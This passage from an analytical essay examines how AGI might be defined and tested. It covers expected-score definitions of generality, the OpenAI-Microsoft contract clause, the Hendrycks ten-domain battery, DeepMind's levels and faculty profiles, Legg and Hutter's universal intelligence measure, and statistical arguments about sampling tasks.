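They argue that evaluation needs only generality. Part of their evidence is that models with higher scores on ARC's earlier benchmarks did not reliably rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from a text. If the benchmarks measured a capacity behind all performance, we would expect the rankings to agree more closely.

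To define generality without a fixed list, Dhar and colleagues start with a probability distribution Q, which gives the chance that each task will come up. They write f(t) for a model's score on task t, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. The model's generality is then its expected score:

*Generality = the average of f(t) when tasks come up with the probabilities in Q.*

The definition allows an infinite list of tasks and doesn't require anyone to believe in a hidden quantity called intelligence. It also makes naming one more failure a much weaker objection. If a task comes up once in a million times, failing it lowers the model's score by at most a millionth of a point, so a critic who wants to lower the score noticeably must find common failures.

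The result now depends on Q, so testers have to choose probabilities for the tasks instead of weights. A hospital and a law firm would choose different distributions, and could rank the same two models differently. Dhar and colleagues say that testers need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but testers still have to choose which distribution the sample should represent.

Their main thought experiment hides this difficulty. Three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that the sports make incompatible demands. Dhar and colleagues conclude that generality does not depend on a fixed set of tasks. But the successful engineer also had a fixed set, which happened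 to be the right one. If the robots then had to play water polo, the one trained for three sports might do no better than the one trained for two.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can also hide whether a model fails only at trivial tasks or only at the hardest. They therefore add a measure of how tightly a model's successes cluster across levels of difficulty, and count a tighter cluster as more general. Taken alone, this measure gives odd results. A system that solved everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would score as about 32 times as general as one that solved everything up to difficulty 10. The measure gives some indication of how predictable a system is, but testers would still need to know how much the system can do.

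### No moment of arrival

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay in May 2025, soon after OpenAI released its o3 model. The economist Tyler Cowen and the business professor Ethan Mollick both called o3 a kind of AGI, while others saw only a small improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why people were still arguing about this if AGI is as momentous as its builders say.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's success was obvious and its effects were immediate, but they don't expect either to be true of AGI. Electricity and computing took decades to change the economy because firms had to reorganise, workers had to learn new methods and governments had to write new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in the same way, whatever a company announces when it releases a model.

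Narayanan and Kapoor divide definitions of AGI by what people would have to observe to apply them. Some, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, concern a system's effects on the world. But those effects depend partly on what people allow AI to do. For example, medical researchers run experiments on people, and if society never lets an AI do so unsupervised, it cannot do that job however capable it is. Other definitions concern the system's inner workings, such as whether it really understands causes. These properties are hard to observe, and systems can pass proxies for them, such as the Turing test, without having them. The most common definitions concern behaviour in tests, which encourages companies to build systems that do well on the tests but not necessarily elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify AGI only after seeing what it had done.

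The example of the medical researcher goes too far. A surgeon who moves to a country that doesn't recognise her licence can't practise there, but she is still as good a surgeon as before. We could likewise define AGI by how well a system would do a job if people allowed it to. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that nobody could find this out in advance, because no simulation captures enough of the mess of real work. That makes AGI hard to recognise early but doesn't make the concept meaningless. The concept of a recession is useful even though economists often identify one months after it began.

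However, a concept that works only in retrospect does not help a government or business that has to decide what to do on the day of an announcement. Later events have supported Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Brockman himself said in 2026 that the single recognisable moment OpenAI once expected had not come.

They are less convincing when they say reaching AGI would have no implications for safety. They admit they could be wrong about self-improving AI, which might bring sudden changes, and they want early warning of it. They answer that definitions of AGI do not track self-improvement, so a system could have one without the other. This supports their recommendation to watch for self-improvement directly, but under a demanding definition of AGI the two might well arrive together.

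### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to decide what AGI was. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their contract from that year became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes.pages.dev, 2026) reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would then end, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, with reason, since OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights by interpreting the words "most economically valuable work".

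The companies tried at least two ways of making the decision less subjective. One was the reported $100 billion profit test from 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of the test's terms, under which OpenAI needed systems with the *ability* to generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could claim. The test still left room for argument, because judging that ability requires a forecast, which accountants can't check the way they check past profits.

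The other was a panel of independent experts, which OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its exclusive rights until AGI. Its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 regardless, including for models built after AGI.

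In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly confirmed that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later the companies replaced both. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Brockman's welcoming reporters to the AGI era that September therefore had no effect on those payments.

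The companies said that they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty, not that they had found AGI impossible to define, and OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through other cloud providers. The panel never ruled on a case, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Still, both companies had lawyers and technical experts, with billions of dollars at stake, and they eventually chose dates and a cap over any test of AGI. When so much depends on a vague threshold, each side has a strong motive to dispute it, and a date is much easier to apply.

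Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, The Decoder notes. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead set the goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but said they would define what this meant when the time came. This goal is no easier to refute than a defined one with no deadline, because OpenAI can choose the definition after seeing what it has built.

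### Open texture

Defenders of the concept can reply that most useful words have no exact boundary. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann went further in his 1945 essay *Verifiability*, arguing that no definition of an ordinary empirical term could foresee every case. He called this feature of words "open texture". If an animal that looked, felt and purred like a cat later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, we would have no rule for deciding whether to call it a cat. "Gold" seems more precise, but chemists could one day find a substance that passes every test for gold and also emits an unknown kind of radiation.

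He used it to explain why nobody can conclusively verify a statement about the physical world. His other reason was that there are always further tests to carry out. Together these reasons come close to the long-tail objection, applied to cats instead of AGI. Nobody stops using the word "cat" because of them, so an endless supply of possible tests can't be a sufficient reason to stop using "AGI".

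Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, though, and AGI has both. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about real piles of sand, while "gold" could become vague if something strange turned up. AGI is much closer to "heap", because the disputed cases are products with millions of users. But Waismann also thought that more precise rules could cure vagueness but never remove open texture. If he was right, people who find AGI too vague can define it more precisely, and they need not worry that the new definition will fail to cover every imaginable machine, since no definition covers every imaginable case.

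### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared progress towards AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. In Los Angeles, "we're driving to the Bay Area" is clear, and nobody needs to know where the region begins. An hour or so away, the passengers may start arguing about whether Santa Cruz counts. They argue because they are close, and the argument gives no reason to doubt that the Bay Area exists. Similarly, the dispute over Astra need not show that AGI was always an empty idea.

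Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, sees AGI in a very similar way but draws the opposite conclusion. In 2026 she described it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When people coined the term in the early 2000s, AI systems did single jobs such as filtering spam, and it helped to have a word for something much broader. Now the best systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. One person may use the word to mean o3 with tools, while another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans. Toner thinks the word does more harm than good when people can misunderstand each other like this without noticing.

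She and Irving disagree less than it seems, because how useful a vague word is depends on its purpose. "The Bay Area" is precise enough for choosing a motorway but not for delivering a parcel. People asking whether AI is becoming broader can keep using the term AGI, but anyone drafting a law, a contract or a forecast needs a more exact one.

Toner suggests several alternatives to AGI, including AI that fully automates AI research, AI that is as adaptable as humans, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. These still have tails of possible failures, though shorter ones than AGI has. A critic could deny that AI research is fully automated by naming one part of it that people still do, and "as adaptable as humans" is already one definition of AGI. Toner also accepts the word "superintelligence" because it names something still far beyond current systems. By her reasoning,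 people will have to give up that word too if AI gets close to it.

Travellers to the Bay Area who keep going will reach downtown San Francisco, where nobody doubts that they have arrived. Similarly, a system that does everything any human can do, including physical work, would be a clear case of AGI, since it would satisfy nearly every definition based on human abilities. If AI develops towards that case, it should meet more and more definitions, and the arguments should fade. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep a very different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from ours. If they are right, it could far exceed us in most respects and still fail at something that any adult finds easy, and people could still be arguing about whether it was AGI long after it had changed their lives.

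## Definitions that put a limit on the list

People who want an answer sooner have to limit what a critic can add. They can write a closed list of abilities and require all of them. Or they can leave the list open and either tolerate some failures or give tasks weights that shrink so quickly that the untested ones hardly matter.

### Ten abilities worth 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a closed list of abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by finding which abilities tend to go together in people. A standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI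 cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and formed ten domains from the rest, so a system does not lose points for being unable to make coffee.

Each domain is worth 10%, divided among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2% each. A system is AGI if it scores 100%.

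| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
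| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their figures, although much stronger models had come out. Anyone could grade a newer model, because the battery consists of task descriptions with examples, and people mark the answers by hand.

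Hendrycks and colleagues chose descriptions over a fixed set of questions because automatic tests usually cover too little of the ability they are meant to measure. They warn that solving the printed examples doesn't prove that a system can do the task, and they want graders to use the best tests available at the time. They also advise graders to rephrase test questions, because companies sometimes train models on them. Their definition therefore limits which abilities count but leaves the questions open. A critic can no longer object that a model can't cook, because cooking isn't on the list, but can still look for a passage whose typos the model misses. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that two graders may disagree about the score.

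### Ninety per cent with no memory

The pass mark is 100%, so a system has to earn every point and the weights make no difference. Rhythm is worth 1%, so a system that could do everything except rhythm would score 99% and would not be AGI. Many well-educated adults have no sense of rhythm either. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, a much higher standard than the well-educated adult in their definition.

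Below 100%, the score depends heavily on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that is perfect in nine domains but has no long-term memory storage, the tenth. It scores 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%. They say that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes the problem to the ordinary average, which lets great strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another.

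Few people with severe amnesia could do an ordinary job without help, though they can still reason and converse well, and we don't say that they lack general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by what an educated adult can do, and most of that depends on remembering what happened yesterday. By their definition, the system should not count as AGI, and "90%" makes it look closer to AGI than it is.

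Using a different kind of average doesn't solve the problem. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, one zero makes the total zero. But if the system learned to do 1% of the memory tasks, its total would jump from 0% to 63%. The ten separate scores are more informative than either total, but they don't give a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is AGI.

The theory behind the battery doesn't determine the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory to score how general a system is, but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. On that scale, a system with perfect scores in every cognitive domain but no ability to sense or move would get 50%.

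The list could also be missing an ability. Psychologists found the abilities on it by studying how people differ, so they may have missed anything that nearly every healthy adult does equally well. Machines often fail at such things. If someone discovered an ability of this kind, the people in charge of the battery would have to either add it, which would reopen the list, or keep a test they knew was incomplete.

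### Which workarounds count as abilities

GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory depends partly on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot remember a software project from day to day can be given the entire project in its context window, the text it can take in at once. A model that cannot reliably recall facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds are expensive and brittle, and fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience.

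The rule against workarounds looks arbitrary. Many models use their skill with language to make up for weak logic by writing out their reasoning before they answer, yet Hendrycks and colleagues don't list this as a contortion. They would also accept an added module as long-term memory if it keeps adjusting the model in response to experience. It is hard to see why an added notebook shouldn't count too, especially since people use notebooks. The rule also assumes that testers can tell where the system ends. A future system might consist of several limited parts that together can do whatever an adult can, and it would fail if testers switched some of them off.

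Hendrycks and colleagues argue more convincingly that the workarounds fail over long periods, but graders could test this directly with tasks that last for weeks. No special rule would be needed, because a workaround would earn the points only if it succeeded.

Whether the harness counts as part of the system can make a large difference. According to Forrester, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's harness and 99.9% with one from OpenAI that improved its memory. Astra solved nearly the whole benchmark only if OpenAI's harness is considered part of the system.

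*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how the parts of a product fit together, and a score for the bare model would not measure how the product performs. One drawback is that, by the same logic, a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Another is that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can go online. Burnell and colleagues say that people taking the same test should at least have the same tools.

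### Levels, and what "most tasks" does to one failure

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, an earlier paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind (2023), tried to define AGI without a closed list. It rates a system separately on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any scientist, so the paper classes it as superhuman but narrow. It classes the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "Emerging", the lowest of five levels.

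At levels above Emerging, the system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level of AGI, the system must meet that level's standard on "most" non-physical tasks, including some that involve learning new skills. The last column of this table describes a hypothetical system.

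| Level | Standard for one task | Share of tasks on which the system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled human | 99% |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | 92% |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | 60% |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | 15% |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | 4% |

This system is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if it means at least 90%, and only an Emerging AGI if it means at least 95%. Morris and colleagues decline to set the figure. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

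As with other definitions that use "most", a single failure has almost no effect. One more failure in a test of 1,000 tasks would lower the share of tasks the system performs at the Competent level from 92% to 91.9%, which matters only if the pass mark lies between the two figures. However, Morris and colleagues also write that to show a system is not AGI at some level, critics need only identify tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Read literally, this would again let critics rule out AGI by pointing to a few failures. It is consistent with the rest of the paper only if critics must identify enough tasks to bring the system below the pass mark.

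Morris and colleagues agree with the long-tail objection that nobody could list every task. They propose a "living benchmark", with a procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks. Critics could still suggest tasks, but they would have to persuade others that the tasks belonged. Morris and colleagues expect that the failures nobody has found will eventually be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. Whether they are right depends on how testers choose the tasks. The paper doesn't include a benchmark, so its ratings of actual systems are only estimates.

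The levels also help explain how people can disagree about whether the same model is AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level and the one in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso, three levels higher, so a system between the two would count as AGI under the first but not the second.

Performance has five levels, but generality has only two, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise this. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality. Five levels would describe a partly general system better, but they would add boundaries for people to argue about.

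### A profile instead of a pass mark

The 2026 DeepMind paper, which shares several authors with *Levels of AGI*, measures ten mental faculties. They are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition.

Hendrycks and colleagues also list ten domains and draw on psychology, but their list differs from that of Burnell and colleagues. They give speed 10% of the score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several domains. The two groups of experts thus set different limits on the list, and a system could satisfy everything on one list but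 not on the other.

Burnell and colleagues would give each system many tasks for every faculty, keep the tasks secret so developers could not train on them, and have an independent party check the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests. Each system's profile would then show what percentage of those adults it beats in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't report profiles of any actual systems, and they say good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce.

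Under this approach, a weak faculty counts against a system much more than a single failed task does. Burnell and colleagues say that lagging behind humans in any of the ten faculties would show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is a good compromise between letting any failure disqualify a system and requiring only that it succeed at most tasks, because critics must find a broad weakness, but strengths elsewhere can't offset it. Critics also can't count one weakness as a thousand separate failures.

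The standard may be too high, however. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses. But half of all people are below the median in any given faculty, so if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The faculties are related, so more people would pass, but many ordinary adults would still fail. A fairer rule would set the minimum for each faculty at the bottom of the normal human range, for example at the 5th percentile.

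Burnell and colleagues reduce the long tail without removing it, and they do not claim that their tests could prove AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

### Weights that shrink

Shane Legg, who co-wrote both DeepMind papers, had worked on a more radical solution with Marcus Hutter years earlier. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a way to measure intelligence across an infinite list of tasks.

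Legg and Hutter describe a task as an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or a job. An agent acts in the environment and receives observations and rewards. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land on heads, winning the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. They require the total reward in any environment to be at most 1, so that results from different environments are comparable.

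To get an overall score, they needed to combine the results from infinitely many environments. They could not weight them all equally, because infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. Instead they gave simpler environments more weight:

*Intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected total reward.*

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

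Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents, on average, for reasoning in this way.

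A simpler environment is not necessarily an easier one. They imagine an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, so its weight is low, but an agent could succeed there by doing nothing.

### Why the untried tasks stop mattering

A simplified example shows how the weights address the long-tail objection. Suppose the first environment has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on forever. The weights add up to 1, so after the first ten environments, testers have covered 1,023/1,024 of the total, leaving about 0.1%.

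Now suppose that the pass mark is 0.8 and an agent earns 0.9 in each environment that testers try. Its final score must be at least what it has already earned, and at most that amount plus all the remaining weight:

| Environments tried | Lowest possible final score | Highest possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.913 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.906 |
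| 10 | 0.899 | 0.900 |

After four environments, the agent has passed, because its score would stay above 0.8 even if it failed every other environment a critic could name. Likewise, an agent that did badly in the first four could already be certain to fail. With these weights, a finite number of tests can prove or refute a claim about an endless list, unless the agent's true score equals the pass mark.

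This works for any set of weights that add up to 1, including the probabilities that Dhar and colleagues use to define generality, so it does not depend on Occam's razor or on computer programs. For example, someone could weight tasks by how often people do them and publish the weights before testing anything.

### What the weights cost

Nobody can calculate the weights that Legg and Hutter chose. To be sure that a 500-bit program is the shortest for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling which will eventually finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore developed a version that testers could run, but it only estimates the original measure.

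The toy example also makes the tail look shorter than it is, because it has only one environment for each program length. In the full measure, many environments may have programs of similar length. The remaining weight still shrinks towards zero, but testers have no general method for working out how many environments they must try before it is small enough.

K also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the language the programs are written in. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a trading game, and another earns the reverse. In a language where the maze takes one bit to describe and the trading game takes three, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so the first agent scores 0.475 and the second about 0.21. If a different language reverses those lengths, the agents' scores swap, although neither agent has changed.

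Mathematicians often ignore the choice of language because it changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This is harmless when a program predicts a sequence, for example, because a different language adds only a limited number of mistakes. But here K is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

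In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded that this dependence makes the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective". Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that choosing a natural language, such as one with short translators to and from other languages, only moves the choice back a step, because we would first have to decide which other languages to compare it with.

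*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't imply that a task matters less because it takes longer to describe. A realistic simulation of a hospital ward might need a program thousands of bits longer than a simple coin game would. Under these weights, an agent could fail at everything a nurse does and its score would barely drop.

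Weighting tasks by how often people do them would avoid this, and testers could estimate the weights. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection would then apply, since another set of weights might be just as reasonable and give a different answer. Weighting solves the problem of the endless list only for people who already agree on the weights. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't include a human level, so using it to define AGI would also mean choosing a pass mark.

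### Fixing the definition before the verdict

Each of these methods leaves someone with a decision to make, about which abilities to include, how many failures to allow or how much each task should count. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for making such decisions openly, before anyone rules on a particular system. It grades a definition as high, partial or low on five questions:

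1. Does it supply a test whose result competent people would agree on?
2. Does it require breadth, in a form that nobody can adjust after seeing the results?
3. Does it say whether the system must act on its own initiative?
4. Does it specify the standard for comparison, such as which humans?
5. Does it keep the same meaning over time, with a record of any changes?

The reason for the first question is that "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who decides whether a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the grades into a total, so a definition's breadth can't make up for a vague standard.

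Aguilera Briones gives the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues high grades for its test, its breadth and its standard of comparison. The last grade seems generous, since most well-educated adults could not score 100%. *Levels of AGI* gets high grades for breadth and for its treatment of autonomy, but only a partial grade for its test, because it describes what a benchmark should be like without supplying one. He also warns that a test can give consistent results without measuring the same thing in a machine as it does in a person.

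When the ARC Prize Foundation replaced its first benchmark with a harder one, it announced the change openly and applied it only to later results. Aguilera Briones still gives it only a partial grade on the fifth question, because nobody can directly compare scores on the old and new versions. A benchmark that changes to keep up with AI therefore loses some of its value as a fixed standard, even if its makers handle the change well.

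Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence about AI will be enough to end the dispute, partly because of an argument by the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Gallie argued that competent people will always disagree about how to apply some concepts, which he called "essentially contested". These concepts, from areas such as politics, art and morality, both describe and praise things. Two people can agree on every fact about how a country is governed and still disagree about whether it is a real democracy, because they value different things about democracy. According to Aguilera Briones, "intelligence" is similar. It is a term of praise, it has many parts, new cases can change how people use it, and rival groups know that the others use it differently.

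He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, especially the condition that rivals must recognise a shared example. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general. If AGI is essentially contested in Gallie's sense, people will go on arguing about it as AI improves, because they will still disagree about which abilities matter. Geoffrey Irving's comparison with driving to the Bay Area suggests instead that the arguments should fade.

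People can agree on a definition for a particular purpose without agreeing on what intelligence is. Aguilera Briones designed his five questions for public verdicts that trigger laws or contracts, and he accepts that other purposes would call for other priorities. A regulator who wants early warning of danger might reasonably choose a definition that sometimes leads people to declare AGI too soon. A company that would lose its rights when AGI arrives would want a definition that rules out premature declarations.

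## Whether a sample of tasks can speak for the untested ones

Testers can try only a small part of what any definition of AGI covers, however carefully it is drawn up. The test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues has only ten domains, but each allows an unlimited number of questions. Someone who claims a system is AGI therefore has to infer from the tested tasks how it would do on the untested ones, and a critic can deny that the tested tasks are any guide to the rest.

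Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, argued that a short test can be a very good guide to untested abilities. He defended the Turing test with his "quick-probe assumption" that nothing could win Turing's game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He compared it to an invented test for great cities, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these on any day almost certainly offers thousands of other things. But Dennett added that a small town could pass cheaply by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a painting.

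A probe of this kind works only if nobody has prepared for it. *The flawed Turing test*, a blog post, describes a school inspector who asks pupils about eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas, and gets excellent answers. He then learns that the principal expected these questions and that the school has taught nothing else for three years, so he can no longer use the answers to judge the pupils' geography. By the same reasoning, we would be more impressed if a machine built to track rats passed the Turing test than if a machine built to pass the test did so.

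Dennett's claim was also about the unrestricted test, in which the judge may ask anything. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a message to an early online mailing list about AI, summarised Dennett's conclusion that this version was strong enough but that weakened versions were everywhere. *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett's later introduction to Turing's paper, compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns difficult judgements into indisputable results. The net shows whether the ball went in but not how good the player is, and a supporter of AGI needs to know how capable the system is.

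### From a probe to a sample

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber gave the quick probe a statistical form. He starts with a dartboard that is partly red. If 75% of randomly thrown darts land on red, then roughly 75% of the board is probably red, and more darts make this conclusion safer. The estimate covers the whole board, including the parts that no dart hit.

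Suppose we count a machine as having a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. It passes the test if it responds sensibly in at least three quarters of the conversations that a judge draws at random. A machine without the general ability has a chance of less than e^(−k/16) of passing by luck, where k is the number of conversations drawn. That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

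The method needs a gap between the two figures, here 50% and 75%. If the requirement were to respond sensibly in *every* possible conversation, a machine that failed one in a million would not meet it, but would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 conversations. Shieber warns against setting the requirement too high, since people don't respond sensibly every time either.

Shieber was mainly answering the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies, like the table in Tim Maudlin's argument. Shieber generously estimates that the universe could store at most 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a table covering every possible conversation of about 670 characters (about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech) would fill the universe. A machine that copes with random samples of longer conversations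 can't be relying on such a table, because the table would have to cover every conversation the judge might have drawn. The machine could still be using simpler tricks, such as stock replies that suit most conversations and fail in unusual ones.

### Three hundred tasks without a failure

The same reasoning applies to a list of tasks. If a system fails a share p of them, the chance that n tasks drawn at random include no failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is about 4.9%. A system that fails 1% or more of the tasks would therefore pass all 300 less than one time in 20. If a system does pass them all, statisticians would say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives almost the same answer, a shortcut they call the rule of three.

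| Random tasks passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Suppose the list has 10,000 tasks and the system fails 1% of them. A critic who knew where to look could publish one of those 100 failures every week for almost two years. Each post would be accurate, and so would a supporter's claim throughout that time that the system could do about 99% of the tasks. The critic and the supporter would disagree only if one thought AGI required all the tasks and the other thought 99% was enough.

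More testing lowers the upper limit on the failure rate but can't realistically bring it to zero. To have a 95% chance of finding a single failure among 10,000 tasks, testers would have to try 9,500 of them. One failure would weaken the evidence by a measurable amount, but it wouldn't ruin the result. If the system failed one of the 300 random tasks, the upper limit would rise from about 1% to about 1.6%.

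The number depends on drawing the tasks at random, which requires either a list or a procedure that gives every task a known chance of being drawn. Someone has to choose those chances, just as Legg and Hutter had to choose their weights. A random sample can represent the tasks on the list, but it can't show whether the list contains the right tasks.

### Random and adversarial selection

Critics rarely draw tasks at random. They usually pick tasks they expect the machine to fail, which is called adversarial selection. Walsh looks for things that are trivial for a child, and French's interrogator asks about invented cereal names. *General intelligence test*, a 2013 blog post, explains why this approach is attractive. A judge could pick any of an enormous number of conversations, so a machine with a narrow set of replies could not be ready for all of them and would eventually say something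 stupid.

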